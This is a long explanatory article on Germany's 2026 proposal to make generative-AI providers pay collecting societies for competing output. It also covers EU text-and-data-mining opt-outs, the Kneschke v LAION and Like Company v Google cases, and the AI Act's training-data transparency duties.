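# Germany's 2026 proposal to make AI providers pay for generated content, and the EU rules on text and data mining

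## What has Germany proposed?

In November 2026 the German government proposed requiring companies that offer generative AI in the European Union to pay when their systems generate texts, music or videos that compete with human works. Collecting societies, which already gather copyright payments for many authors and publishers, would distribute the money, but only to rights holders who let AI developers train on their works free of charge. Rights holders who object to such training would get no share and would continue to negotiate their own licences with AI companies.

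The proposal is part of Germany's response to a 2026 consultation on copyright by the European Commission, the EU's executive body. It is a non-binding position rather than a bill, and the Commission, which drafts EU legislation, may adopt, change or reject it. By late November the Commission had closed the consultation but had not presented a draft. Hesse's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2026) reports that Germany and fourteen other member states asked the Commission for a legislative proposal on 20 November. Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026), drawing on the news agency AFP, puts the group at thirteen countries.

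The German news agency dpa obtained a copy of the German submission and reported on it on 27 November. DER AKTIONÄR carried the dpa report that morning as *Bundesregierung will KI-Anbieter zur Kasse bitten* (2026), roughly "Federal government wants to make AI providers pay up". The government had not published the submission by 28 November, according to Cornelißen's *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (2026), the fullest account of its contents. Public knowledge of the submission therefore comes from dpa's report and a speech that the justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, gave on 9 November. These sources provide limited evidence about a proposal that depends heavily on the meaning of "compete".

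### Training, output and the rights around them

Generative AI can involve other people's works at two stages, training and output. During training, a developer copies a very large collection of texts, images or recordings and uses it to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until the model can produce similar material. This happens before any customer uses the model, and often in another country. Output is the story, song or picture that the system produces when a user types a request. It may not resemble any single work in the training collection, or it may occasionally reproduce one. A legislature can regulate either stage without regulating the other. *KI* (Staats, 2025), a set of slides for a Berlin copyright conference by Robert Staats, a managing board member of the German collecting society for texts, VG Wort, discusses rules for "input" and "output"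 separately.

Copyright begins when an author creates a work, without registration. Its central feature is the exclusive right, which is a right to forbid a use, such as copying a novel or turning it into a film. Initiative Urheberrecht, an alliance of German authors' and performers' organisations, describes an exclusive right in a statement to the German parliament as the power to decide whether someone may use or alter one's work. The holder of the right can also sell permission, which is called a licence. A publisher needs a licence to print the novel, and a film company needs another to adapt it. The two sides negotiate the price.

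Sometimes the law replaces the power to forbid a use of a work with a claim to payment, called a remuneration right. For example, public libraries in Germany can lend out a novel without asking the novelist, but she has a claim to payment for the lending. Because she cannot refuse or negotiate, someone else has to set the amount.

A levy is one way of raising such money. A law or published tariff sets a charge on a product or service, and a central body collects the money and divides it among the people entitled to it. Germans may copy many works for private use, for example, and the manufacturers and importers of printers and smartphones pay a levy for that. The levy applies to phones because people generally use them for copying, and nobody tracks which songs or articles a particular owner has copied.

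Collecting societies act as intermediaries between rights holders and those who pay them. A composer signs a contract with GEMA, the German society for musical works, or a journalist signs one with VG Wort. The society sets tariffs or negotiates them with the users, collects the money, deducts its administrative costs and pays out the rest under a distribution plan. This is usually the only practical way for a single novelist to collect small sums from thousands of libraries or device makers.

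Training involves copying, so it falls within copyright holders' exclusive rights. But Article 4 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive, the text-and-data-mining exception, lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computer analysis unless the rights holder has opted out by expressly reserving the use. Authors who opt out regain the exclusive right and can sell licences, but without an opt-out they have no claim to money for training, on the usual reading of that rule. Germany would keep this arrangement and add a payment when the finished system generates something.

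### A payment for generating content

Germany has proposed that providers of generative AI services pay when their models produce content that competes with works created by people, according to tagesschau's *Bundesregierung will KI-Anbieter zur Kasse bitten* (2026). In *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten*, Schwarzkopp (2026) names the song generators Suno and Udio and Google's music model Lyria as the kind of music service that would have to pay. The government's stated aim is for rights holders to receive "a fair share of the value created" through the use of AI systems in the EU, according to the dpa report Schwarzkopp quotes.

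Hubig had outlined the idea on 9 November at Initiative Urheberrecht's annual copyright conference in Berlin. *KI Newsletter #31* (2026), from the German photographers' association FREELENS, likens the event to a party congress for copyright. Cornelißen quotes Hubig as saying that payment should be tied to the place where AI generates content, "regardless of whether works are recognisable in the output".

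That clause is the most unusual part of the scheme. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a crime story set on a North Sea island, and the chatbot writes one that borrows no sentence, character or plot from any existing book. Copyright protects a work's particular expression, not its genre, style or setting, so no crime writer could object to the story or charge for it. Under Hubig's approach the provider would pay anyway. The payment would rest on the idea that generative AI earns money in markets that human authors supply, with models that learned from human works, rather than on any borrowing from a particular author.

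Hubig also argued on practical grounds that EU law applies to generation in the EU, wherever the developer trained the model. Claims based on training are much harder to enforce. A claimant has to prove that their work was in the training collection, which Cornelißen points out is usually possible only if the work is recognisable in the output. Courts must also decide which country's law applies. Hubig cited a Munich court that applied US law to training in the United States in GEMA's case against Suno. In her view, a rule based on training alone would be insufficient.

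She had sounded more patient a year earlier. At the same conference in November 2025, she said she hoped for clear judgments in the pending cases, and that "we must discuss legal changes" if the licensing market did not noticeably pick up, according to a press release by Initiative Urheberrecht (2025). The government has since proposed a claim that does not depend on that market. Its November 2026 submission also carries more political weight than the speech, because it is the answer of the whole federal government rather than one minister.

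The idea was already in circulation. At the 2025 conference, Staats had sketched a right to payment for AI output, which would also apply whether or not the original work remained recognisable, and had stressed that this was his personal view. In February 2026 GEMA (2026) told the Bundestag, the German parliament, that AI-generated content increasingly competes directly with human works, and that the law should therefore cover output as well as training. Cornelißen notes that Hubig's wording is close to these proposals, but adds that nothing proves the government took the idea from them. The collecting societies have a stake in the idea because they would administer a potentially large new stream of money and cover their costs out of it. This is a reason to read their arguments with some care, though it doesn't show that the arguments are wrong.

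The academic paper *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung* ("Paths to a basic AI remuneration") argues that the AI industry has its own interest in keeping human authors in business. It holds that models that keep recombining the same repertoire produce flatter and worse content, and that they need fresh human work to reflect new events and new forms of expression. A payment on output is better suited to supporting authors than a fee for each copied book, because it can continue for as long as people use the systems.

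### Two novelists

Suppose Clara, a crime novelist, leaves her books open to AI training. Developers who have lawful access to them may copy them without paying her. An AI service later starts writing crime stories for readers in the EU. If these stories count as competing with human crime fiction, the provider would pay a collecting society, which would give Clara a share under its distribution plan. She would not need to show that any of the stories resembles hers. On Hubig's account of the idea, she should not have to prove that a particular model trained on her books either. In exchange, she could not stop the service or negotiate the rate.

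Jonas opts out and so regains his exclusive right over training. A developer that wants to train on his novels now needs permission from him, or from his publisher if the publisher holds the relevant rights. He can refuse, or he can agree on conditions such as a fee, a time limit or a ban on stories modelled on his detective. If a developer wants his books badly enough, Jonas may do better than Clara.

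But if no developer contacts Jonas, he gets nothing. The AI service competes with his novels just as it does with Clara's, and its provider may be paying for that competition, yet none of the money goes to him. Competition in the market for crime fiction triggers the payment, but only authors who have given permission to train, as Clara has, are entitled to a share.

Schwarzkopp's examples of individual licensing are Warner Music's deal with Suno and Universal Music's with Udio, and both music companies have huge catalogues. *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a discussion paper from the European digital-policy organisation Open Future, argues that where licensing happens at all, it happens between the largest AI developers and the largest rights holders. Open Future has reason to stress the weakness of individual deals, because it is arguing for its own collective payment scheme,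 tied to training. Even so, a large AI company seems unlikely to open negotiations with one mid-list crime writer. For authors in Jonas's position, opting out under the German scheme would mostly mean keeping control of their work without being paid for it.

The government may intend that. Cornelißen thinks it wants to make the open track attractive to small rights holders who will never negotiate with an AI company. This is an inference, but it is sensible and fits the Commission's aims. In the call for evidence that Open Future quotes, the Commission wants both to improve creators' pay and to give AI providers easier access to protected content. Paying only authors who leave their works open would help with both. Initiative Urheberrecht instead wants developers to have to ask permission before any training and also to pay for output, so that authors would not have to choose between control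 over their works and a share of the payment.

Parts of the example are guesswork. The reports describe the beneficiaries as those who make their works available for training free of charge. That could mean every author who has never opted out, or only authors who take some active step, such as registering their works with a collecting society. A novelist who has never heard of the exception could be paid only under the first reading. It is also unclear what would happen to an author who opts out after a model has been trained on her books. She might lose her share of the payments for that model's output, even though her novels were used to train it.

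### Proof of compliance, easier opt-outs and the news media

The submission's second major demand is that anyone offering an AI model in the EU show that they comply with EU copyright law, wherever they trained the model. Even a developer that did all its copying in California or Shenzhen would presumably have to show that it had respected European opt-outs, though it is unclear from the public accounts what would count as proof.

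The output payment would avoid the question of where training took place, because it attaches to something that happens in the EU. This duty of proof would address the question directly by making compliance with European rules a condition of doing business in Europe. It would also require the provider to produce evidence. Today, an author who suspects that a developer ignored her opt-out must find the evidence herself, in training data she cannot see.

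Germany also wants to make opting out easier and to let rights holders check whether developers have honoured their objections. Without that check, the licensing track would achieve little, because a developer that can take Jonas's novels without his noticing has no reason to pay him. Although the proposal has drawn attention mainly for the payment on output, half of what it promises depends on better enforcement at the training stage.

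Chatbots can draw readers away from news publishers, a problem neither novelist has. When somebody asks about this morning's cabinet meeting, the chatbot may search the web, read several newspapers' articles and summarise them. The user then has little reason to visit the newspapers' websites, so the publishers lose advertising and subscription income. Each such answer uses the publishers' work afresh, separately from any training on old articles.

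The government asks for less in the part of its submission on news media. According to Cornelißen, it wants only an examination of whether EU copyright law has gaps on this point and whether publishers can actually enforce the press publishers' right, which the 2019 directive created to give them control over certain online uses of their articles. Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Kommt ein EU-Vergütungsmodell?* reports that media companies should get better protection, which is a fair description of the aim but not yet a measure. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output*, presents the payment on output as the government's chosen means of closing the gap for publishers, but Cornelißen describes no request in the news media part beyond the examination. Publishers might well benefit from the general payment too if a summary of the news counts as competing content,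 which has yet to be defined.

### The government's own warning, and what it leaves open

In its submission, the government warns that new rules could make foundation models more expensive or restrict their availability. Other companies build their products on these large general-purpose models, so the effects would reach well beyond the few firms that train them. A provider might raise its prices to cover the payment, as Cornelißen expects from experience with other charges. It might also decide that the European market is not worth the trouble and withhold a model from it. Mills links the warning to the duty to prove compliance, while Schwarzkopp and Cornelißen report it as a warning about new rules in general. Neither Schwarzkopp nor Cornelißen mentions a cap, or an exemption for small providers, that would address the concern.

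Neither the rate nor the basis for calculating it has become public. A provider could pay a share of its revenue, a sum per user or a sum per generated item, and each would fall on different companies. Mills's headline calls the payment a tax, which is misleading because the money would go through collecting societies to rights holders, not into a public budget. Schwarzkopp writes of a new "claim to remuneration", which is closer to the design that dpa described, although the legal form remains open. Mills also gives 27 November as the date on which Germany submitted its paper, but that is the date of dpa's report.

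The largest gap is the test for competition. German reports refer to content that competes with human works. Mills says the content must compete "directly" and must replace human work in a commercial context, which would change the scheme considerably. If a man has a chatbot write a poem for his grandmother's birthday, he might otherwise have bought a card with a verse in it, so under the German reports' wording the poem may well compete with a human work. Under Mills's version, a private poem probably would not count. Cornelißen raises the case of software. Competition seems obvious for advertising copy or a generated picture, but is unclear for program code or a list of test cases. It is also unclear whether the test would apply to single outputs or to whole services. Judging each of the billions of texts that chatbots produce would be unworkable. Judging whole services would be workable,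 but a general-purpose chatbot writes crime stories and also fixes spreadsheets, and its provider would want to pay only for the stories.

Enforcement is just as open. On 27 November a justice ministry spokesperson told the news agency dts, whose report appears in UNTERNEHMEN-HEUTE's *Urheberrecht*, that it was an "important concern" for authors to receive an appropriate share of the value that generative AI creates. The spokesperson left open how the government would enforce such measures against providers from China, many of which are now entering the European market, and referred the agency to upcoming consultations at EU level. A company that serves Europeans through a browser and has no staff or assets in the EU is harder for a collecting society to bill than one with an office in Dublin or Munich.

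## What does the EU text-and-data-mining exception allow, and how do rights holders opt out?

The choices open to Clara and Jonas come from a rule that the EU adopted in April 2019, three and a half years before ChatGPT appeared. At that time, a typical text-and-data-mining program read thousands of medical papers to find which drugs appeared alongside which side effects. Such a program has to copy the papers first, and copying falls within the rights holder's exclusive right even if no person reads the copies. Some scholars thought the right should not cover such copying, because mining does not exploit a work as a work. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The New Copyright Directive* explains that the EU legislature preferred an explicit exception, for legal certainty. The Commission's first draft contained an exception only for non-commercial research. The broader exception that AI companies now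 rely on was added during the negotiations.

### Two exceptions without payment

Article 2(2) of the EU's Copyright Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique" that analyses digital text and data to generate information, including but not limited to patterns, trends and correlations.

Article 3 covers scientific research. Universities, research institutes, libraries and museums may copy and mine works they have lawful access to, and rights holders cannot opt out. According to *Articles 3-4*, a guide by White and Bogataj Jančič that presents the views of the research libraries' association LIBER and the digital-rights group Communia, researchers may also keep the copies, and neither a contract nor a technical lock can prevent this.

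Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies that mine for profit, under three conditions. The developer must have lawful access to the work, for example through an open web page or a paid subscription, but not through a pirate site. It may keep the copies only for as long as the mining requires. The rights holder must not have expressly reserved the use. The time limit is loose, since a company that trains a new model every few months can argue that it always needs its collection. A reservation under Article 4 has no effect on Article 3, so Jonas can use one to block an AI company but not a university.

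Neither exception entitles rights holders to payment. According to the directive's preamble, member states should not provide compensation for mining, because an exception for research bodies would do rights holders hardly any harm. That may have been true of universities in 2019, but it is a weak reason to let companies copy works for free when they sell in the same markets as the authors.

Germany wrote the general exception into section 44b of its Copyright Act in 2021 and the research exception into section 60d. Section 44b permits copying of lawfully accessible works for automated analysis, but the user must delete the copies once they are no longer needed for it. Its opt-out rule is stricter than Article 4 of the directive, which it implements. Article 4 mentions machine-readable means as one example of an appropriate way to reserve rights in online content, while section 44b(3) gives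 a reservation for a work on the web no effect unless it is machine-readable. However, the directive's preamble counts a website's terms and conditions as machine-readable means, even though they are written in ordinary language.

### How Jonas opts out

Jonas first has to check whether he is entitled to opt out. If his publisher holds the exclusive digital rights, the publisher has to do it. According to Staats in *Gesetzliche Regelungsansätze bei KI-Nutzungen urheberrechtlich geschützter Werke*, a collecting society can also opt out for all the works it manages, as GEMA has done for its musical repertoire.

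The form of the opt-out depends on whether the work is online. For a printed book with no online edition, a sentence on the copyright page may be enough, because the preamble accepts a simple declaration for works that are not on the web. For online works, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Most websites use robots.txt, a plain text file that tells automated programs which pages they may fetch. It sets rules by name for crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI developers. KIberblick's *Gemeinsames robots.txt-Signal gegen KI-Training* (2026) describes how operators who want to keep a site out of AI training have so far had to list GPTBot for OpenAI, ClaudeBot for Anthropic, Google-Extended for Google and so on. Such a list leaves out any crawler the operator doesn't know about.

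Opting out may soon become simpler. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft announced that they would recognise one common entry. The same day, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted the technical draft, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. A site writes a group of rules in robots.txt using existing commands, but puts a label for AI training where a crawler's name would normally go. Jonas could close his whole site to training except the folder with his press photos.

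A rights holder could easily misunderstand the opt-out entry. Under the draft, a general rule against all crawlers does not count as a refusal of AI training, so a site that has blocked every crawler for years still has to add the new group. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, found that none of the three companies was honouring the entry on 1 November. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI calls the effort voluntary and promises it for "the coming months". Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that Microsoft will stop accepting two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as an AI opt-out on 1 March 2027, and that sites relying on them will lose their protection unless they switch.

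The companies differ on what the entry covers. Rijo reports that at Google it will also cover grounding, the live retrieval of web pages for its Gemini chatbot's answers. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) describes the entry as covering only training, which matches the draft but apparently not Google's plans.

The draft is one engineer's submission and has no formal standing or endorsement from the IETF, which began its own work on the problem nearly two years ago. Cooper (2026) complains in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the companies' announcements leave out important context about that process. Other formats include the TDM Reservation Protocol, from a community group at the web standards body W3C. It lets a publisher attach a refusal to a page or file, with a link to licence terms so that a developer can see whom to ask for permission. The directive doesn't name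 any of these formats, so the courts must decide whether a given reservation counts.

A robots.txt file covers only the site that hosts it. If a bookshop's website displays the first chapter of Jonas's novel, or a fan posts a long passage on a blog, a crawler visiting those sites won't see the opt-out in Jonas's own robots.txt file. In law his reservation should still apply, since Article 4 refers to reserving the use of works rather than web pages, but the crawler has no way of knowing about it. An opt-out embedded in an e-book file stays with the file but is lost when someone copies out the text. GEMA's blanket opt-out in principle applies wherever a song appears, but a crawler that finds a GEMA song on a blog has no obvious way to recognise it. Opting out now also does not undo copies that developers have already made.

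### Kneschke v LAION

The leading German case concerned a refusal written in ordinary language. In 2021 LAION, a non-profit association that compiles datasets for AI training, downloaded a photo by Robert Kneschke from a stock photo agency's website and compared it with its text description. The agency's terms prohibited "automated programs" from scraping or downloading, according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, and Kneschke argued that this was a valid opt-out. LAION's public dataset contains more than 5.85 billion image-text pairs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*.

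The Regional Court in Hamburg dismissed Robert Kneschke's claim against LAION in September 2024. According to Hogan Lovells, the court held that LAION's copying infringed his copyright in principle but fell under the research exception. On 10 December 2025 the Higher Regional Court dismissed his appeal and held that LAION could also rely on the general exception. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* explains the appeal court's reasons.

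The judges held that an opt-out needs no particular format, but that a machine must be able to "understand" it. The agency's clause prohibited bots, scraping and caching but did not mention text and data mining. A program would have had to interpret the wording to conclude that mining was prohibited, and in the court's view no program could do that in 2021. Language models now read terms of use without difficulty, so the wording that was insufficient in Kneschke's case might be a valid opt-out for pictures a crawler collects in 2026.

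The ruling on research also weakens opt-outs. LAION gave its dataset away to anyone, including companies, but the court still counted creating it as scientific research. An author therefore cannot use an opt-out to stop an association like LAION from copying a work and listing it in a public dataset. A company that later downloads the work for its own training makes a new copy, which should need to qualify under Article 4 rather than the research exception. But that company may work from the dataset and never see the page where the author or agency opted out.

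According to heise online's *AI Training*, the Hamburg judges allowed a further appeal because the legal questions were of fundamental importance. The case is now pending at the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. Because LAION compiled a dataset rather than training a model, the court could decide the case without fully addressing what developers later do with such data.

### Do crawlers obey?

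Creative Commons, the organisation behind the open licences, complains in its submission to the Commission's consultation, *Key Issues* (2026), that there is "no respect" for existing tools such as robots.txt, but it gives no figures. For *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim and colleagues changed the robots.txt files on their university's websites in a controlled way and used server logs to follow 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. The bots were less likely to follow stricter rules, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file at all.

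One university's websites are a narrow sample, and a bot can use a false name. The larger problem is that a server log records only visits. Jonas can see from his log that a crawler ignored his file, but not whether his chapter ended up in anyone's training data. The log also contains nothing about the copy at the bookshop.

A public register of opt-outs could help with copies on other people's sites, because a developer could look up a title wherever it found the text. Staats traces the idea of such a register at EUIPO, the EU's intellectual property office, to a draft report in the European Parliament. On 19 October 2026, Creative Commons was still asking for both an agreed standard and an EU registry. Germany's demand for easier opt-outs fits with these proposals. However, a register would need reliable ways to match a passage or picture to an entry, and it would cover only rights holders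 who had heard of it.

### Is training a generative model "mining" at all?

Everything so far assumes that Article 4 covers generative AI. If it does not, developers need a licence for every protected work they copy in the EU, whether or not the author has opted out, and Clara would have a claim today.

The exception's definition of text and data mining includes any automated technique that finds patterns and correlations. AI training seems to fit because it captures regularities in texts, such as which words tend to follow which. The Hamburg appeal court thought that limiting the exception to older kinds of data analysis would contradict the legislature's wish to enable machine learning. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, also requires providers to respect opt-outs under Article 4 of the EU copyright directive, which would be odd if that article had nothing to do with training.

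The objection concerns the output. A table of drugs and side effects tells a doctor something about the medical papers but isn't read in place of them, whereas a model trained on crime novels can write crime stories that somebody may well read instead of the novels. On this view, the developer wants the authors' manner of expression in order to make a product of the same kind, and "information" doesn't describe that well.

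The objection is stronger under the three-step test in international copyright law. The test permits an exception only if it applies to certain special cases, does not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and does not unreasonably harm the rights holder's legitimate interests. The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) stresses that the mining exceptions have to pass this test like any others. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* argues that outputs that substitute for the originals count against an exception under the test, even though substitution alone is not infringement.

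German scholars disagree about whether the exceptions cover AI training. Staats cites Tim Dornis against coverage and Matthias Leistner for it, and wants the legislature to declare that the exceptions do not apply. The current text does seem to cover training, because its definition of text and data mining is broad and a later EU law builds on it. The case against coverage is stronger as a reason to change the rule, because the rule's drafters did not have generative models to consider.

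In GEMA's case against OpenAI, a Munich court held that section 44b does not cover song lyrics that a model has memorised, because a lasting copy inside the model no longer serves any mining (Mondaq, *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*). A developer could therefore be free to train on a song and still be liable for a model that retains it.

### Like Company v Google

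The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, now has its first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian news portal operator, sued Google after Gemini summarised one of its articles about relocating dolphins (Verfassungsblog, 2025). A Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice in April 2025, and the Court heard the case in March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. Two of the questions were about training and the others were about the chatbot's answers.

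Maciej Szpunar, one of the court's Advocates General, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. An Advocate General proposes a solution to the judges, who often follow it but do not have to. The judges have begun deliberating but have not yet given a judgment.

The Advocate General advises the court not to answer the questions about training. The case contains no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and the press publishers' right, on which the company relies, covers only the "online use" of articles, which in his view does not include training. He answers the questions anyway, for completeness. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the exception generally permits developers to train language models on protected works without payment.

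*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) is the most authoritative statement on the scope dispute so far, but Szpunar warns that some of his views on the hypothetical matters are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. If the judges in Luxembourg follow his advice, they will not rule on training at all. The Federal Court of Justice could then refer the question to them in Kneschke's case.

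Under the Advocate General's opinion, developers may train for free only if they respect opt-outs, avoid obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries, and do not get around technical barriers. KIberblick reports that the Advocate General accepts robots.txt and Google-Extended as valid ways to opt out, and thinks that even a clause in a site's terms of use can suffice if current crawlers reliably interpret it. This is close to the Hamburg test, but applied to the technology of 2026 instead of 2021.

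He also finds that the exception passes the three-step test, while accepting that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing income. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, lists both concessions, along with his point that copyright does not protect authors against competition as such. Critics of free training will be able to quote the two concessions. The point about competition is awkward for Germany, because competition with human works is what would trigger its proposed payment.

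The Advocate General is less favourable to Google on the chatbot's answers. Anyone may repeat the facts in an article that Gemini retrieves. However, a provider may infringe the publisher's right if its chatbot gets past a paywall or similar barrier, or if the answer recognisably reuses so much of the article's wording that the reader no longer needs the original. The Court of Justice of the European Union adds that the provider is responsible when such uses are inherent in its business model or when it has taken no credible measures against them.

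The publisher's claim therefore depends on the wording, whereas Hubig wants providers to pay whether or not any work is recognisable. Under the opinion, a provider would owe Like Company nothing if its chatbot reported the dolphins' move entirely in its own words, from an article that anyone can open. Under the German scheme, the provider might have to pay if a news summary counts as competing content.

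### What a right to refuse is worth

Opting out costs rights holders little, but it doesn't earn them money by itself. They can earn money only if a developer wants the work enough to pay for it and expects trouble for using it without permission.

Rights holders can enforce an opt-out only if they can detect that their works were used, and the Like Company case shows how hard that is. The company alleged that Google had trained Gemini on its articles, but when the dispute reached the Court of Justice, the Advocate General found nothing to support the allegation. According to KIberblick, the Advocate General points rights holders to the summaries of training data that the AI Act requires from providers. Staats considers those summaries too limited and suggests making it easier for authors to prove use. He notes that Anthropic's copyright settlement in the United States included a database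 where authors can check whether their works are affected, so AI companies can evidently name the works they used when required.

Negotiation is the other obstacle. The Advocate General believes his reading leaves press publishers "in a strong bargaining position", because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. By Schrepel's count, 34 of the opinion's 239 points contain claims about the market, and 18 of those cite no source. He adds that the opinion cites none of the five competition authorities that have examined dealings between publishers and Google since 2020.

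His main objection comes from the opinion itself. Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot, and the Advocate General acknowledges that a publisher who blocks them may affect how its site appears in search results. The publisher therefore risks losing the readers it depends on, while a chatbot provider that loses one newspaper can use another. The argument is strongest for live retrieval. It applies only partly to training, because Google-Extended lets a site refuse training for Gemini without blocking the search crawler. But rights holders can be replaced in both cases, and this is a worse problem for Jonas than for a newspaper, because a model can learn to write crime stories from other people's crime novels.

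Making opt-outs easier to enforce would help rights holders with something to sell, but it could push Europe towards a market that suits few of them. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, from a group of independent copyright scholars, warns that a rash ruling could lead to a licensing economy in which mostly non-European multinationals offer AI as a service, with creators' consent and the distribution of revenue still unresolved. Individual contracts are expensive to negotiate, and Schrepel notes the Advocate General's remark that a tariff may work better where those costs are high.

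Staats sees a deeper fault in the design, because authors gain nothing by leaving their works open to mining. He therefore expects opt-outs to become routine in most creative fields, and the exception to cover less as the tools for opting out improve. He concludes that the law should require permission from the start. Others make the same prediction but would abolish the opt-out for AI training. A book by Pukas proposes doing this with a statutory payment for authors, while Hofmann would do it without one. Germany's payment would instead give Clara a reason to leave her novels open.

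## What does the AI Act already require of AI providers on copyright?

Under copyright law, Jonas has to detect violations of his opt-out and sue over them himself. The AI Act sets conditions for offering AI in the EU and adds a public regulator. For general-purpose AI models, the European Commission itself checks whether companies meet those conditions. These models can perform a wide range of tasks competently, and other companies can build them into their own products.

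The language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini clearly count as general-purpose models. A model that only makes songs may not be general enough to qualify, so Suno, which Schwarzkopp names as a service that would pay under the German scheme, may have no copyright duties under the Act.

### A policy and a summary

Article 53 of the Act gives providers two copyright duties, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive. They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, using a template from the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties but not from these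 two, so a Chinese company that offers its model in Europe as a free download still needs a copyright policy.

A provider can have a copyright policy and still infringe copyright. Suppose it writes careful rules for its crawlers, but one crawler copies Jonas's chapter anyway. If the copying happened in the EU, the provider has probably infringed his copyright, but it is less clear that it has breached the AI Act. Under Recital 108, a numbered paragraph in the Act's preamble, the AI Office should monitor the two duties without assessing the training data work by work. It can ask how a company's crawlers handle opt-outs, but it is not supposed to check whether the data included a particular novel.

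The AI Act does not change who needs permission to mine copyrighted works. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) cites recital 105, under which providers need authorisation to mine works whose owners have opted out, as the Copyright Directive already requires.

### What Jonas could learn from a training summary

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (July 2025) describes the template's purpose as providing a "common minimal baseline" of public information. A provider first identifies the model, the kinds of data it used (text, images, audio, video) and the size of the datasets. As PYMNTS explains, the core of the form is the part on sources, which covers public datasets compiled by others, private datasets that the provider licensed or obtained through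 intermediaries, and material scraped from the web. Shoosmiths' *AI transparency* also lists users' data, synthetic data from other AI models and offline material that the provider digitised itself. The provider must also describe what it did to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content.

For scraped material, the provider names its crawlers, gives the period of collection and lists the top 10% of domains by amount of data scraped. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

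Jonas's own website, with one chapter and some press photos, would almost certainly fall into the 90% that nobody has to list. The bookshop that displays his first chapter might be listed, but he would learn only that a crawler had collected a lot of data from a site with thousands of books. If a developer had scanned printed novels, the summary should mention the kind of source but need not give the titles. A photographer may learn more, because if the summary names a public dataset such as LAION's, he can search it for his own pictures.

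The legislature chose this level of detail deliberately. Under Recital 107, the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, and it should protect trade secrets. The European Commission recommends that, on request, providers tell rights holders more about the use of their works on particular domains. Jonas could ask about his chapter on the bookshop's site, but the provider would not have to answer.

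Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the AI Office for settling for broad ranges on the size and composition of datasets in the template, where Open Future's own blueprint had proposed precise figures. But precise totals would not have helped Jonas much, because he needs to know about one book. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* points out that the summary leaves the burden of proof with rights holders.

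It also says that information published for European readers could expose a provider to lawsuits in the United States, where courts are still deciding whether training counts as fair use. Some developers might then decide not to launch models in the EU. This risk gives companies a reason to disclose as little as possible. Tech Policy Press' *How big AI developers are skirting a mandate for training data transparency* found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI that used the template. OpenAI has since said that it is publishing them, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026).

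Maynard's *EU AI Act training transparency* lists Anthropic, Mistral and xAI as companies that described their training data in a paragraph of general prose instead of using the template. He attributes the gaps largely to the longer deadline for models that were on the market before August 2025, but that deadline cannot explain one of his examples, Anthropic's Fable 5, which is newer. His personal blog post is undated, so the companies may have filed since.

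### The Code of Practice

Article 53 does not explain what a good copyright policy contains, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives some guidance. Independent experts drafted the code for the AI Office, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the copyright chapter consists of five measures.

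Measure 1.1 commits a signatory to write its copyright policy in a single document, keep it up to date and assign responsibility for it within the company. The Code encourages but does not require signatories to publish a summary of the policy, so an author may never see it.

Under Measure 1.2, signatories promise that their crawlers will not get around paywalls or other technical barriers, and will exclude websites that courts or public authorities in the EU have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. Because the promise covers only crawling, it would not obviously stop a company from obtaining a pirated book collection in some other way, although using one would still fail the lawful-access condition of Article 4.

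Under measure 1.3, signatories commit to using crawlers that follow robots.txt. According to the European Commission, the commitment also covers later versions of the protocol if the IETF shows that they are workable, and other machine-readable formats that standards organisations adopt or that an EU-level process identifies. The Commission is running such a process. No standards organisation has yet adopted the common training signal that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft announced in October, and the EU process has not yet identified it.

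The same measure touches on the publishers' complaint that they cannot refuse AI without risking their place in search results. It encourages signatories that run search engines to ensure that opting out of training does not harm a site's indexing. "Encourages" is weak wording, given how little bargaining power publishers have on this issue.

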